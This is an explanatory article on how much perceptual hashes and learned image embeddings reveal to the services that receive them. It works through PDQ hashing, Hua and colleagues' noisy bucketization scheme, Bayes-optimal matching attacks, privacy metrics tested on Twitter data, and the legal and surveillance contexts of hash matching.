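# Inference attacks on image embeddings: how much a released representation reveals about whether two images are similar

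## What is an image embedding, and who receives it?

An image embedding is a fixed-length code, made of bits or real numbers, that a program computes from an image so that similar images get nearby codes. Comparing two codes takes far less computation than comparing two images, and whoever compares them doesn't need to see the images. Social media companies use embeddings to recognise known abuse images when someone uploads them again. Search engines use them to find images similar to a given one, and face recognition systems use them for nearly all their comparisons. In many of these uses, the device or company that holds the image sends the code to someone else's server. The server's operator doesn't receive the image, but the code still carries some information about it, because otherwise it would be useless for comparison.

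Embeddings come in two broad kinds. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits or small integers, built to stay almost unchanged when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits the image. A learned embedding is a longer vector of real numbers that a trained neural network computes from the image.

### Why a file hash misses an edited copy

For a long time investigators identified known files with cryptographic hashes such as MD5 and SHA-1, which turn a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file changes the whole string, so these hashes find exact copies quickly and reliably but are by design "completely useless" for finding similar files (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*). Converting a JPEG to a PNG, for example, changes the hash but not the visible picture. Images change all the time as they circulate, sometimes because an offender adds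 a logo or a caption, but often only because a messaging service recompresses them. Each time a hash fails to match a copy, a police officer has to look at the same abuse image again.

A perceptual hash starts from the picture as a viewer sees it and ignores the bytes of the file. The usual measure of how far apart two such hashes lie is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two bit strings differ:

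$$\Delta(u,v) = |\{\,i : u_i \neq v_i\,\}|$$

A service picks a threshold T and treats two images as near-duplicates when the distance between their hashes is at most T. This works only if the hash function gives copies of the same picture nearby hashes and unrelated pictures distant ones.

### PDQ, step by step

Facebook released such a function, PDQ, as open source in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, gave the sharing of hashes between companies as one of its purposes. Its recipe is public, which is one reason researchers who study leakage so often work with it. Hua, Namavari and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing*, describe the computation, and the documentation of a version in the Go programming language on pkg.go.dev adds a preliminary step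 that shrinks large images to at most 512 by 512 pixels. After that:

1. The program converts the colours to luminance, a single brightness value per pixel.
2. Two passes of a Jarosz filter, a kind of moving average, smooth the brightness values and reduce the picture to a grid A of 64 by 64 cells.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites that grid as a sum of waves of light and dark. Up to a constant factor, the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

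$$B_{uv} = \sum_{x=0}^{63}\sum_{y=0}^{63} A_{xy}\,\cos\frac{\pi u(2x+1)}{128}\,\cos\frac{\pi v(2y+1)}{128}$$

4. The program keeps the 16 lowest frequencies in each direction, 256 numbers in all, and throws away the other 3,840.
5. It takes the median of the 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, and a quality score. A low score means the picture is too uniform to hash well, such as a photograph of clear sky.

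The low frequencies hold the broad layout of light and dark, and the discarded ones hold fine detail. Recompression and resizing mostly disturb fine detail, so they flip few bits or none. Raising the contrast multiplies all the numbers, including the median, by the same factor, so the bits don't change. Cropping, however, shifts and stretches the picture within its frame, which changes every wave.

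Dalins and colleagues measured this on 225,887 images that police had taken from ten Australian child abuse investigations, counting a distance of 30 or less as a match. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched, and nearly 95% kept exactly the same hash. Adding text moved most images by fewer than 10 bits. When a large opaque logo was placed in one corner, PDQ missed just over half of the copies. Cropping less than 5% of the picture pushed the distance past the threshold, and with about 20% gone the hashes looked nearly random relative to the originals. Rotation beyond about 5 degrees had much the same effect. So a PDQ hash works very well for identifying one particular framing of a particular picture.

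The choice of threshold T is a matter of judgement. According to Hua and colleagues, the white paper that describes PDQ recommends values between 32 and 70. Two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. If the bits were independent coin flips, most distances between unrelated images would be within about 16 of 128, and a pair would differ in 70 bits or fewer less than once in a trillion comparisons. In real photographs, however, Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were 1 more often than others, most visibly within the abuse corpus. They suspect this is because pictures of one genre share a composition, as passport photographs do with a head and shoulders against a flat background. False matches therefore come mainly from pictures that look alike, and the coin-flip figure is best read as a lower bound on how often they happen.

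PhotoDNA and NeuralHash are two other perceptual hashes. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, produces 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. NeuralHash produces 96 bits. Apple designed it for a 2021 plan to check photos on their way to iCloud, but later dropped the plan. Even 96 bits allow about 8 × 10²⁸ different codes, far more than the number of photographs in existence, so a short code can still single out one picture.

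### Learned embeddings, and two meanings of "similar"

A learned embedding comes from an encoder, a neural network that a developer has trained on a very large number of images. OpenAI's CLIP learned by pairing pictures with their captions. Meta's DINOv2 learned without captions or labels, by giving similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of one picture. The base-sized DINOv2 model outputs 768 real numbers per image. For such vectors the common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

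$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b, written cos(a,b), equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many systems first scale every vector to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2cos(a,b), so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

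The two kinds of embedding also capture different kinds of similarity. PDQ hashes capture what Hua and colleagues call syntactic similarity, where two files show essentially the same picture, perhaps at different quality, while CLIP vectors capture semantic similarity, where two pictures share features, such as the same person. If two photographs show the same dog on different days in different parks, their PDQ hashes will probably be about as far apart as those of two random images, but their CLIP vectors will probably be close.

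A general-purpose encoder is also a fairly good copy detector, though it may match different photographs of the same object. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports a test in which one such encoder, DINOv2, had to find the original of an altered image in a registry, with a threshold that allowed only one false match in ten million pairs. DINOv2 detected 65.0% of the altered images, while the best network trained specifically to detect copies reached 75.5%. Near-copies in a product catalogue produced most of the false matches in that benchmark.

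A developer can also turn a learned embedding into a hash. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) takes the 768 numbers of a DINOv2 embedding and applies principal component analysis, a standard way to compress a vector into fewer, uncorrelated numbers. It keeps 96 of these and records only the sign of each, which gives 96 bits that a service can compare by Hamming distance. NeuralHash works similarly. The output looks like a PDQ hash, but the bits come from a network's features, so they may reflect what a picture shows as well as its pattern of light and dark. We can therefore infer little about what a service's hashes reveal from the fact that it "only stores hashes".

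### Who ends up holding the codes

A service that matches images can ask its clients for the image itself. With Microsoft's hosted PhotoDNA service, for example, the client uploads a picture, and the service hashes it and deletes the original. Alternatively, the client can compute the hash and send only that. The operator then never receives the picture, but every client must have access to the hash function, including those who want to defeat it. Cryptography can hide even the hash, but this takes considerable computing time. If the client sends the hash unencrypted, privacy depends entirely on what an embedding reveals.

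Organisations that share hashes hold the largest collections derived from illegal material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, and similar bodies maintain databases of hashes of child abuse images and pass them to platforms, which check uploads against them. Davis and Rosen describe the same practice for terrorist propaganda, with Facebook sharing hashes with other companies through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Takedown services receive hashes of private pictures from the people who would be harmed most by a leak. Someone who fears that an intimate picture of themselves will spread can hash it on their own device and send the hash to StopNCII or, if the picture was taken before they turned 18, to NCMEC's Take It Down.

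Provenance services hold embeddings of ordinary pictures. C2PA, a technical standard, attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a media file, but taking a screenshot or uploading the file often removes the record. A registry can restore it by looking up a fingerprint of the picture, which may be a perceptual hash or a learned embedding. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the C2PA record itself contains such a fingerprint, so anyone who reads the record also obtains the embedding. Singhi and colleagues propose a registry in which companies that run image generators would enter a hash of every picture their customers make. Their design encrypts the entries because a leaked hash might help someone reconstruct part of a customer's prompt.

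Commercial software transfers far more learned embeddings than any of the cases above. A shop that offers search by photograph, or a company that wants its archive searchable, sends images to an embedding API, a paid service that returns one vector per image. It then stores the vectors in a vector database, a system built to find nearest neighbours quickly, often hosted by a different company. The API provider sees the images, but the database host receives only the vectors, which customers may assume are harmless. Face recognition works similarly, using an encoder trained to give photographs of the same person nearby vectors. The operator stores a vector for each person it enrols and compares new faces with the stored vectors.

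Law now pushes services toward hash matching, most firmly in the United Kingdom. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) describes a "clear legal expectation" that relevant services use perceptual hash matching, or demonstrably equivalent tools, against known intimate images shared without consent. The measure is part of a code of practice, so providers may meet their duties by other means. It took effect on 30 September 2026. By late October the regulator, Ofcom, had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). On 16 November it announced stronger rules on child abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). These rules extend hash matching to more sites,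 including pornography services, according to *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. In the European Union, companies decide whether to use hash matching. The legal basis for voluntary detection there lapsed on 3 April 2026, and a new regulation restored it until 3 April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*.

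Leakage from embeddings matters most in encrypted messaging. On an ordinary platform, the server already has the picture and can hash it, so the hash gives it no new information. When only the sender and the recipient can read a message, any check against a server's database has to start on the user's device, and whatever the device sends is new information for the server.

### The adversary and its aims

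Hua and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the matching service's servers and is "semi-honest", or honest but curious. This adversary runs the protocol correctly but studies every message that arrives. This modest assumption covers a company that mines its own logs, and an employee or a government with access to them. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) also considers an outsider who breaks in and copies the database. The outsider gets only the data the service stored, but gets all of it at once. The operator also sees queries that the service never stores, along with the account and time of each.

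Both can usually compute embeddings themselves, since PDQ is open source, PhotoDNA leaked, and many encoders are free to download or open to anyone with an API account. An adversary can therefore compute the code of any picture it has and compare the result with the codes it holds, and nearly every attack on embeddings starts this way.

Some attackers try to defeat matching, either by altering an abuse image so that it goes undetected or by altering a harmless one so that it is flagged. This is a separate problem from inference, and it has drawn more attention. Hawkes and colleagues include a table of seven earlier works on attacking perceptual hashes. Six concern evasion or forged matches, and only three recover anything about the image behind a hash.

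An adversary who wants information may be after any of four things.

In the simplest attack, the adversary picks an image, perhaps a political cartoon or a leaked document, and tries to determine whether a client's embedding came from it. Hua and colleagues call this a matching attack and warn that an operator could use it to monitor who receives any picture on a watchlist. In their strict version, the client's image counts as a match only if it has the same perceptual hash as the chosen image.

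The adversary may instead want to learn whether two embeddings came from similar images, without having either image. If two accounts submit the hash of the same unpublished photograph, their owners have quite possibly been in touch, and the adversary can notice this without learning what the photograph shows.

The recipient may instead want to learn what the image shows. Embedding inversion means reconstructing the image, or a description of it, from the embedding alone. Recovering only some of the content also counts, such as whether the image contains a person or where it was taken.

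The last question is membership, meaning whether a given image was used to train the encoder or belongs to a stored collection. A photographer might ask this to find out whether a company trained on their work without permission. Revealing membership is more worrying when the collection is something like a clinic's patient archive, because belonging to it is itself a private fact.

Protection against one of these aims does not guarantee protection against the others. A service can blur its codes until no single match is certain and still reveal that a picture shows a face. Hua and colleagues analyse matching from a single query. They suspect that their protection also helps against the recovery of partial content, but they offer no evidence either way.

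## How does an adversary test an embedding against a chosen image?

If the client sends a full perceptual hash, the matching attack takes a single comparison. The service operator hashes its target image and checks whether the client's hash is equal to that hash or, to catch edited copies, within the threshold T of it. The operator can also search a large collection of pictures for those whose hashes are closest to the client's.

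For PDQ, equal hashes are very strong evidence of the same picture. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs. On average the pairs differed in half their bits, as expected, and even the closest pair differed in 10 of the 256. Photographs of faces are somewhat more likely to collide, at least under Apple's shorter NeuralHash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities and found 24, about one in 8,400, that had exactly the same NeuralHash as a visibly different photograph. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people. Even for faces, collisions are so rare that they do very little to hide which picture a client has.

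Editing a picture doesn't do much to hide it from the operator either. McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 of the photographs and hashed them again. Only 23% kept exactly the same PDQ hash after heavy JPEG compression, and only 1.6% did after being enlarged by half. But compression changed about 2 bits on average and enlargement about 6, far below the usual thresholds, so an operator with the full hash would still recognise nearly all of these copies. Cropping would hide a picture from the operator, but it would also prevent the service's legitimate matching.

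### Two ways to send less

Hua and colleagues looked for a message that reveals less than a hash but still lets the server narrow its search. In their approach, similarity-based bucketization, the client first sends a coarse embedding, a deliberately shortened or noisy code, and the server uses it to select a "bucket" of possible matches from its database. The client's image is then compared only with the images in the bucket. In the simplest version, the server sends the client all the hashes in the bucket, and the client compares them with its own. Slower cryptographic protocols can also hide those hashes from the client. In each case only the client learns the result, so a messaging app could warn its user about a known piece of disinformation without alerting the operator.

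Hua and colleagues compare this to a phone that sends a blurred version of its location and gets back a list of nearby restaurants. The more the phone blurs its location, the longer the list has to be. A client that sends its full hash has no privacy, while sending the same message as every other client reveals nothing but forces the server to treat its whole database as the bucket.

The most obvious compromise is a coarse PDQ hash, which keeps only the 4 lowest frequencies in each direction and so has 16 bits. The server fills the bucket with every database image whose 16 bits are close enough to the client's. This protects clients poorly because a given image always produces the same 16 bits, so the operator can rule out the target whenever the codes differ. When they match, few other images could have produced the same code, because there are 65,536 possible codes.

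Hua and colleagues therefore propose a scheme that uses chance in two places. Write F for the hash function, here PDQ, and w for the client's image. The client does the following:

1. It computes the full 256-bit hash v = F(w).
2. It picks d of the 256 positions at random, without repeats. Call this set of positions I.
3. It copies out the d bits of v at those positions.
4. It flips each copied bit with probability γ, independently of the others. Call the result p.
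5. It sends I and p to the server.

The server then builds the bucket:

1. For each image w′ in its database, it takes the bits of F(w′) at the positions in I.
2. It counts how many of them differ from p.
3. It adds w′ to the bucket if k or fewer differ.

The client picks new positions and new flips for every query. The method works for any perceptual hash that uses Hamming distance.

The bucket is useful because a random sample of positions preserves distance on average. Two near-duplicates that differ in 32 of 256 bits, or one eighth, should differ in about 1.1 of nine random positions on average, while unrelated images should differ in 4.5. If the client flips each bit with probability 0.05, the average for the near-duplicates rises to about 1.5, and the average for unrelated images stays at 4.5. A threshold k between these values keeps most near-duplicates and drops most other images.

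If no bits were flipped, a single mismatch would prove that the client's image did not have the target's hash. Because of the flips, any mismatch or agreement may be noise. For their main setting, Hua and colleagues suggest sending nine bits and flipping each with probability 0.05. At least one bit is then flipped in 37% of messages, so most messages contain nine true bits, but the operator can't tell which messages those are.

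### The prediction game

To say how much such a message gives away, one needs an exact definition of the adversary's task. Hua and colleagues express the question it wants answered as a predicate, a function that is true or false for every image. For a target image w_adv, the matching predicate is

$$f(w) = \begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } F(w) = F(w_{adv})\\ \text{false} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

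Hua and colleagues then define a prediction game in a few lines of pseudocode. The game requires a distribution D, which gives the probability that a client's image is any particular picture.

1. Draw an image w at random from D.
2. Run the client's algorithm on w and give the output to the adversary.
3. The adversary answers true or false.
4. The adversary wins if its answer equals f(w).

Cryptographers usually want a scheme in which no adversary can do noticeably better than guessing at such a game. That standard would rule out bucketization, because the server needs some information to narrow its search. Hua and colleagues therefore allow the adversary some advantage and measure it. They also put no limit on the adversary's computing power, since the scheme does not rely on a cryptographic problem that a faster computer might solve.

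Because the predicate requires identical hashes, most copies of the target that have been heavily compressed or enlarged don't count as matches in the game, even though a person would see the same picture. An operator looking for any version of the picture will be at least as confident of a match as one looking for the exact hash, since every exact match is also a near-duplicate. The gap can be large, so a low probability of an exact match doesn't guarantee a low probability that the image is some version of the picture. For example, an enlarged copy that differs from the original in 6 of 256 bits agrees with it in all nine sampled positions about four times in five, so a message that matches the original usually matches the copy too.

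### The best possible guess

An adversary that knows D can calculate the exact probability of a match given the message. Hua and colleagues call this adversary Bayes-optimal because it applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and no other adversary could extract more from the same message.

Two quantities go into the calculation. One is the frequency of each hash. If several images have the same hash, their probabilities add up:

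$$D_F(v) = \sum_{w:\,F(w)=v} D(w)$$

The other is the number of mismatches m(v), which counts the positions in I where the hash v differs from the message p.

Suppose first that the client's hash really is v. For the client to have sent p, it must have flipped the m(v) bits that differ and left alone the d − m(v) bits that agree. The flips are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr[p \mid I, v] = \gamma^{\,m(v)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,d-m(v)}$$

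Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a hash after the message is proportional to its frequency times the probability that it would have produced the message. The probability of choosing the positions I belongs in this product too, but the client chooses them without regard to the image. It is therefore the same for every hash and cancels. Dividing by the total over all possible hashes gives Hua and colleagues' first theorem:

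$$\Pr[v = v_{adv} \mid I, p] = \frac{D_F(v_{adv})\;\gamma^{\,m(v_{adv})}(1-\gamma)^{\,d-m(v_{adv})}}{\sum_{v'} D_F(v')\;\gamma^{\,m(v')}(1-\gamma)^{\,d-m(v')}}$$

Here v_adv is the target's hash. The sum covers all 2²⁵⁶ bit strings, but a hash that no client's image has contributes zero, so the adversary only needs to go once through a list of the hashes in circulation, count the mismatches for each and add up the products. For a few hundred thousand hashes, the sum is trivial to compute.

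The formula is easier to read as a contest between the target and a single rival v′. The ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{\Pr[v_{adv}\mid I,p]}{\Pr[v'\mid I,p]} = \frac{D_F(v_{adv})}{D_F(v')}\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^{m(v')-m(v_{adv})}$$

The adversary starts with the ratio of the target's frequency to the rival's and multiplies it by (1 − γ)/γ for each mismatch the rival has beyond the target's count. This factor is 9 when the flip probability γ is 0.1, and 19 when it is 0.05. If γ is zero, a single mismatch rules out a hash, and the remaining hashes keep their relative frequencies. The coarse PDQ hash works the same way, with the same fixed set of 16 bits for everyone. If γ is one half, the factor is 1 and the adversary learns nothing from the message, but the server can't build a useful bucket from it either.

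The threshold k does not appear in the formula. The server already has I and p before it applies k, and it can compute the bucket for any value of k, so the bucket contains no information about the client that was not in the message. A larger bucket makes the service less likely to miss a near-duplicate and adds work to the second stage, but it does not change the client's exposure. The server selects the bucket from its own database, while the adversary's uncertainty concerns all the images that clients send, including those in no database.

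However, k still matters indirectly when choosing a design. A service that wants smaller buckets without missing more near-duplicates may have to ask clients for more bits, which leak information. Better privacy protection has to come from changing what clients send. For example, in *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), clients add fake queries so that the server sees an anonymised, noisy stream of lookups.

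### Five images and three bits

Suppose clients send only five different images, each with its own hash, and the adversary knows how often they send each one. A client samples three positions of its image's hash, flips each bit with probability 0.1, and sends the result, 101. The adversary wants to know whether the client has image D, which makes up 10% of the images clients send.

A three-bit hash with no mismatches gets the weight 0.9³ = 0.729. One mismatch gives 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, two give 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, and three give 0.1³ = 0.001. The adversary multiplies each weight by the image's frequency, then divides each product by their sum, 0.1202.

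| Image | Frequency | Its bits at the three positions | Mismatches with 101 | Weight | Frequency × weight | Probability after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 111 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.03240 | 27.0% |
| B | 30% | 011 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.00270 | 2.2% |
| C | 15% | 001 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.01215 | 10.1% |
| D (target) | 10% | 101 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.07290 | 60.6% |
| E | 5% | 010 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.04% |

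Three noisy bits have raised the probability of the target, D, from 10% to about 61%. Image A is still plausible because it is so common, and before the message it was four times as likely as D. Its one extra mismatch then shifted the ratio by a factor of 9 in D's favour, to 9 to 4. Without the flips, only D would have remained and the adversary would have been certain.

Noise can also mislead the adversary. Suppose the client has image D, but noise flips the first bit and the message reads 001. Image C then matches the message in every position, while D has one mismatch. The same calculation gives C a probability of 75% and D only 5.6%, which is lower than before the message arrived. A client with image D sends this message about 8% of the time.

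### From five images to a real service

Real clients send far more than five images, but a rough version of the formula still works. Assume that the hashes of all other images agree with the message in each position half the time, as unrelated PDQ hashes do on average. The mean weight per position for such a rival is then half of 1 − γ plus half of γ, which is always one half. If the target's hash makes up a share s of all requests and agrees with the message in all d positions, its probability is about

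$$\frac{s\,(1-\gamma)^d}{s\,(1-\gamma)^d + (1-s)\,2^{-d}}$$

If a popular target accounts for one request in 500, a "match" verdict has a 99% chance of being right with 16 noiseless bits, as in the coarse PDQ scheme. With nine noiseless bits the chance is 51%, and a flip probability of 0.05 lowers it to 39%. Hua and colleagues got similar nine-bit results when they simulated the attack on real Twitter images with a target about this popular. The adversary's "match" verdicts were right 53% of the time without noise and 40% with it.

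Without noise, each additional bit of the message that agrees with the target doubles the odds of a match. With a flip probability of 0.05, it still multiplies them by 1.9. Nine agreeing bits without noise multiply the odds by 512, just enough to raise the probability of a match from one in 500 to one half. Shortening the message from 16 bits to nine therefore protects the client much more than the flips do, though with nine bits the flips bring the probability below one half.

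### What the adversary is assumed to know

In the model, the adversary has perfect knowledge of D, meaning every image clients might send and how often they send it. Hua and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, so they describe their analysis as conservative. The operator of an encrypted messenger can't count how often each image is sent. The operator could estimate the frequencies from public social media, but these may differ from the frequencies in private messages.

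An adversary with an incomplete list of candidate images tends to be overconfident, because leaving out any rival image raises the probability it assigns to the target. Suppose that in the five-image example the adversary doesn't know about image A. It leaves A out of the sum and calculates 83% for the target, when the correct figure is 61%. This may protect a client who does have the target, since the adversary's verdicts become less reliable, but it doesn't help a client who is wrongly suspected.

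An operator may also know things the model leaves out, such as which country a client lives in, which groups it belongs to or what was in the news that day. Hua and colleagues don't model such side information explicitly, but they note that changing the distribution can account for it. In the five-image example, if the operator has reason to think this client is three times as likely as others to have image D, relative to the other images, the probability after the message rises from 61% to 82%. The analysis is therefore conservative about an operator that treats all its clients alike, but could understate what an operator can infer if it knows something about the person it is watching.

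In principle, the same arithmetic also answers some questions about partial content, which Hua and colleagues leave open. If images A and D both show a certain politician, the adversary can add their probabilities to get an 88% chance that the client's picture shows this politician, up from 50%, without determining which of the two pictures the client has. This calculation only works for images on the adversary's list, so it can't describe a private photograph that the operator has never seen.

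The model also leaves out an operator that tampers with its database to make harmless pictures trigger warnings. But such tampering can't make the client's first message reveal more, because the client itself picks the positions and the flips.

The formula applies to each message separately. If the operator can tell that several messages came from the same picture, the protection weakens rapidly, because each message has new positions and new flips.

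## How should the adversary's success be measured?

The matching formula gives the adversary a probability for each message it receives. To decide how many bits clients should send, a designer needs to summarize millions of these probabilities in one or two numbers. Hua and colleagues score the same adversary with three common machine learning metrics. On the same messages, one metric can show no leak while another shows an almost complete failure of privacy.

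### Accuracy gain, precision and AUC

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, means little when matches are rare. If one request in 500 matches the target, an adversary that ignores every message and always answers "no match" is right 99.8% of the time. Hua and colleagues therefore subtract b, the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer, and rescale the rest:

$$\varepsilon_{acc} = \frac{\Pr[\text{verdict is right}] - b}{1-b}, \qquad b = \max\big(\Pr[f(w)=\text{true}],\ \Pr[f(w)=\text{false}]\big)$$

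This accuracy gain is 0 for an adversary that does no better than the trivial strategy and 1 for one that is always right.

Accuracy gain treats both kinds of mistake alike. An operator with a watchlist probably cares more about its "match" verdicts, so Hua and colleagues also use precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \Pr[f(w)=\text{true} \mid \text{verdict "match"}], \qquad \text{recall} = \Pr[\text{verdict "match"} \mid f(w)=\text{true}]$$

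The adversary answers "match" whenever the calculated probability exceeds a threshold. A high threshold usually gives high precision but low recall, because the adversary answers "match" only in the clearest cases. To prevent an adversary from scoring well by finding a single easy match, Hua and colleagues report the highest precision it can reach while its recall stays above a required level ρ.

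The last score, AUC, needs no threshold. It stands for the area under a curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms, and it equals the chance that a random matching request gets a higher probability than a random non-matching one. Pure guessing gives one half, so Hua and colleagues stretch the scale to run from 0 to 1:

$$\varepsilon_{auc} = 2\Pr[\text{score}(w_{true}) > \text{score}(w_{false})] - 1$$

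### The Twitter simulation

Hua and colleagues used public retweets as a stand-in for private messages. They started with about 1.19 million tweets with image links, all from interactions with American political candidates between September 2018 and January 2019. About 485,000 of the images were still available to download. They counted each post or retweet of one of these images as a client request, which gave 1.2 million requests with 256,049 distinct PDQ hashes. They could get retweet counts for only 13% of the tweets.

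They chose the most frequently shared hash as the adversary's target. It accounted for 2,533 requests, or 0.2%, and a popular target favours the adversary. They then drew a random set of positions, ran the client's algorithm on every request, and let the adversary calculate its probabilities. They repeated this with 10 to 20 sets of positions. They also gave the adversary the threshold that worked best on the data, whereas a real adversary would have to fix its threshold in advance.

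With eight bits and no noise, precision was 37% at full recall, the accuracy gain was 0 in some runs, and AUC was close to 100%. These results are compatible. At 37% precision, the adversary flags about 6,800 requests to catch all 2,533 matches, so about 4,300 of the flags are false alarms. Always answering "no match" would produce only 2,533 errors. The most accurate strategy is therefore to ignore the messages, which makes the gain 0. But the false alarms are only 0.4% of all non-matching requests. The adversary ranks the matches above the other 99.6%, which gives an AUC of about 99%.

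The first two scores quickly get worse for the client as bits are added. Precision passed one half at nine bits, and the accuracy gain was 45% at ten bits. The 16-bit coarse PDQ hash gave the adversary nearly complete success on all three scores. Sixteen bits from random positions protected the client about as poorly, so at that length choosing new positions for each query offers little protection against a single-message attack.

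AUC can't help a designer choose between these settings, because a bucketization scheme with a low AUC would have to put most of the database in the bucket or lose many of the images it is supposed to find. The server uses the message to discard unrelated images, and AUC measures how well the message separates those images from the target. Suppose a scheme keeps 95% of similar images in the bucket but only 9.3% of the whole database, which is roughly what Hua and colleagues achieve with their preferred settings. An adversary could check whether its target landed in the bucket and break ties at random. Its rescaled AUC would be the difference between the two rates, about 0.86, even before it used the finer detail in the message.

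### What noise does to precision and recall

With nine bits, 5% noise lowered precision from 53% to 40% for an adversary that needed to find no more than half of the matches. Precision fell much further when the required recall was higher.

Without noise, every request for the target agrees with the target's hash in all nine positions, so the adversary finds all of them at the same threshold. With noise, only 63% of those requests still agree in every position. To find more, the adversary has to accept messages with a mismatch, and many more unrelated images fit those. Assuming, as before, that unrelated hashes agree with a message half the time at each position, the trade-off for a target with a 0.2% share looks like this:

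| Mismatches the adversary accepts | Share of matches it finds | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 39% |
| One or none | 93% | 9% |
| Two or fewer | 99% | 2% |

The noise therefore protects clients more than the drop from 53% to 40% suggests. It also hides more than a third of the people who have the picture from any adversary that requires 40% precision. This effect doesn't show up when the required recall is 50%, because the adversary can still reach that recall.

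### Is precision below 50% good enough?

Hua and colleagues aim to keep the adversary's precision below 50% at any recall above zero, so that most of its "match" verdicts are wrong. Releasing nine bits, each flipped with probability 0.05, meets this goal on the Twitter data, even for the most popular picture. If the operator accuses a user on the basis of one message, the user can answer that such accusations are more often false than true.

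This guarantee holds on average over the random positions. Some sets of positions separate the target from its popular rivals better than others do, and the adversary can see which set it received. For an unlucky client, the probability may therefore be above 50% even if the average is 40%.

The limit of 50% also carries an assumption about what the adversary wants. An adversary that minimises its total number of errors answers "match" only if a match is more likely than not. If no message ever pushes the probability that high, the accuracy gain is exactly 0, so the 50% goal and an accuracy gain of zero amount to the same requirement. But this adversary minds a false accusation exactly as much as a missed target. In general, acting on a probability p pays off when

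$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed target}}{\text{cost of a false accusation}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At a probability of 40%, the right-hand side is 1.5, so an operator that considers a missed target twice as bad as a false accusation will act on the message. An operator that can easily check its suspicions may act on far weaker evidence. The message raised the probability that the client has the picture from 0.2% to 40%, a factor of 200.

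Legal systems, too, allow intrusive steps on less than even odds. In the United States, police need "probable cause" for an arrest or a search. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of American trial judges, quotes an appeals court as saying that this standard does not require the officer's belief to be "more likely true than false". The responding judges' answers varied widely, but on the whole they put probable cause at nearly the same figure as the civil standard of "more likely than not", so many of them might refuse a warrant at 40%. A brief street stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard.

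Authorities who face fewer constraints can act on less than a 40% suspicion. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed a leaked police database from Xinjiang, the home region of China's Uyghur minority. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in the regional capital searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times for about 50,000 files on a master list. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, roughly 0.1%, and used such matches to pick people for interrogation. More than half of the matched files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

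Those searches used MD5 hashes, so the matches were practically certain. If police had used a test with 40% precision to find the same 1,400 phones, they would have flagged about 3,500 people, 2,100 of them wrongly. Precision below 50% protects people only if the adversary suffers some consequence for being wrong, and 2,100 extra interrogations would hardly have deterred a force that had already searched 1.2 million phones.

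Even organisations that do bear such a cost sometimes pass on flags without checking them. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how Germany's federal police accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material over two legal YouTube videos. The police had apparently not looked at the videos, and admitted the mistake only after the journalist asked. A correct match can also point to an innocent person. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, in Internet Policy Review, reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Intruders had hijacked their accounts and posted abuse material, which automated detection then flagged. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. Precision in the matching attack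 measures only whether the picture is the right one, so it would count all the flags on these hijacked accounts as successes.

### Measures that ignore how common each image is

Precision and accuracy gain both depend on which images clients send and how often, so a 40% result on Twitter may not hold for another service. Several older measures avoid this dependence by using either the most a message could reveal or the worst case over all possible image frequencies.

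#### Local differential privacy

The best known of these measures is local differential privacy, which Google, Apple and Microsoft use when they collect statistics from people's devices. A randomised algorithm M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every possible message y,

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

No message can then shift the odds between two inputs by more than a factor of e^ε, regardless of what the recipient already knew or is trying to learn. This guarantee would also cover questions about partial content, which the matching attack leaves out.

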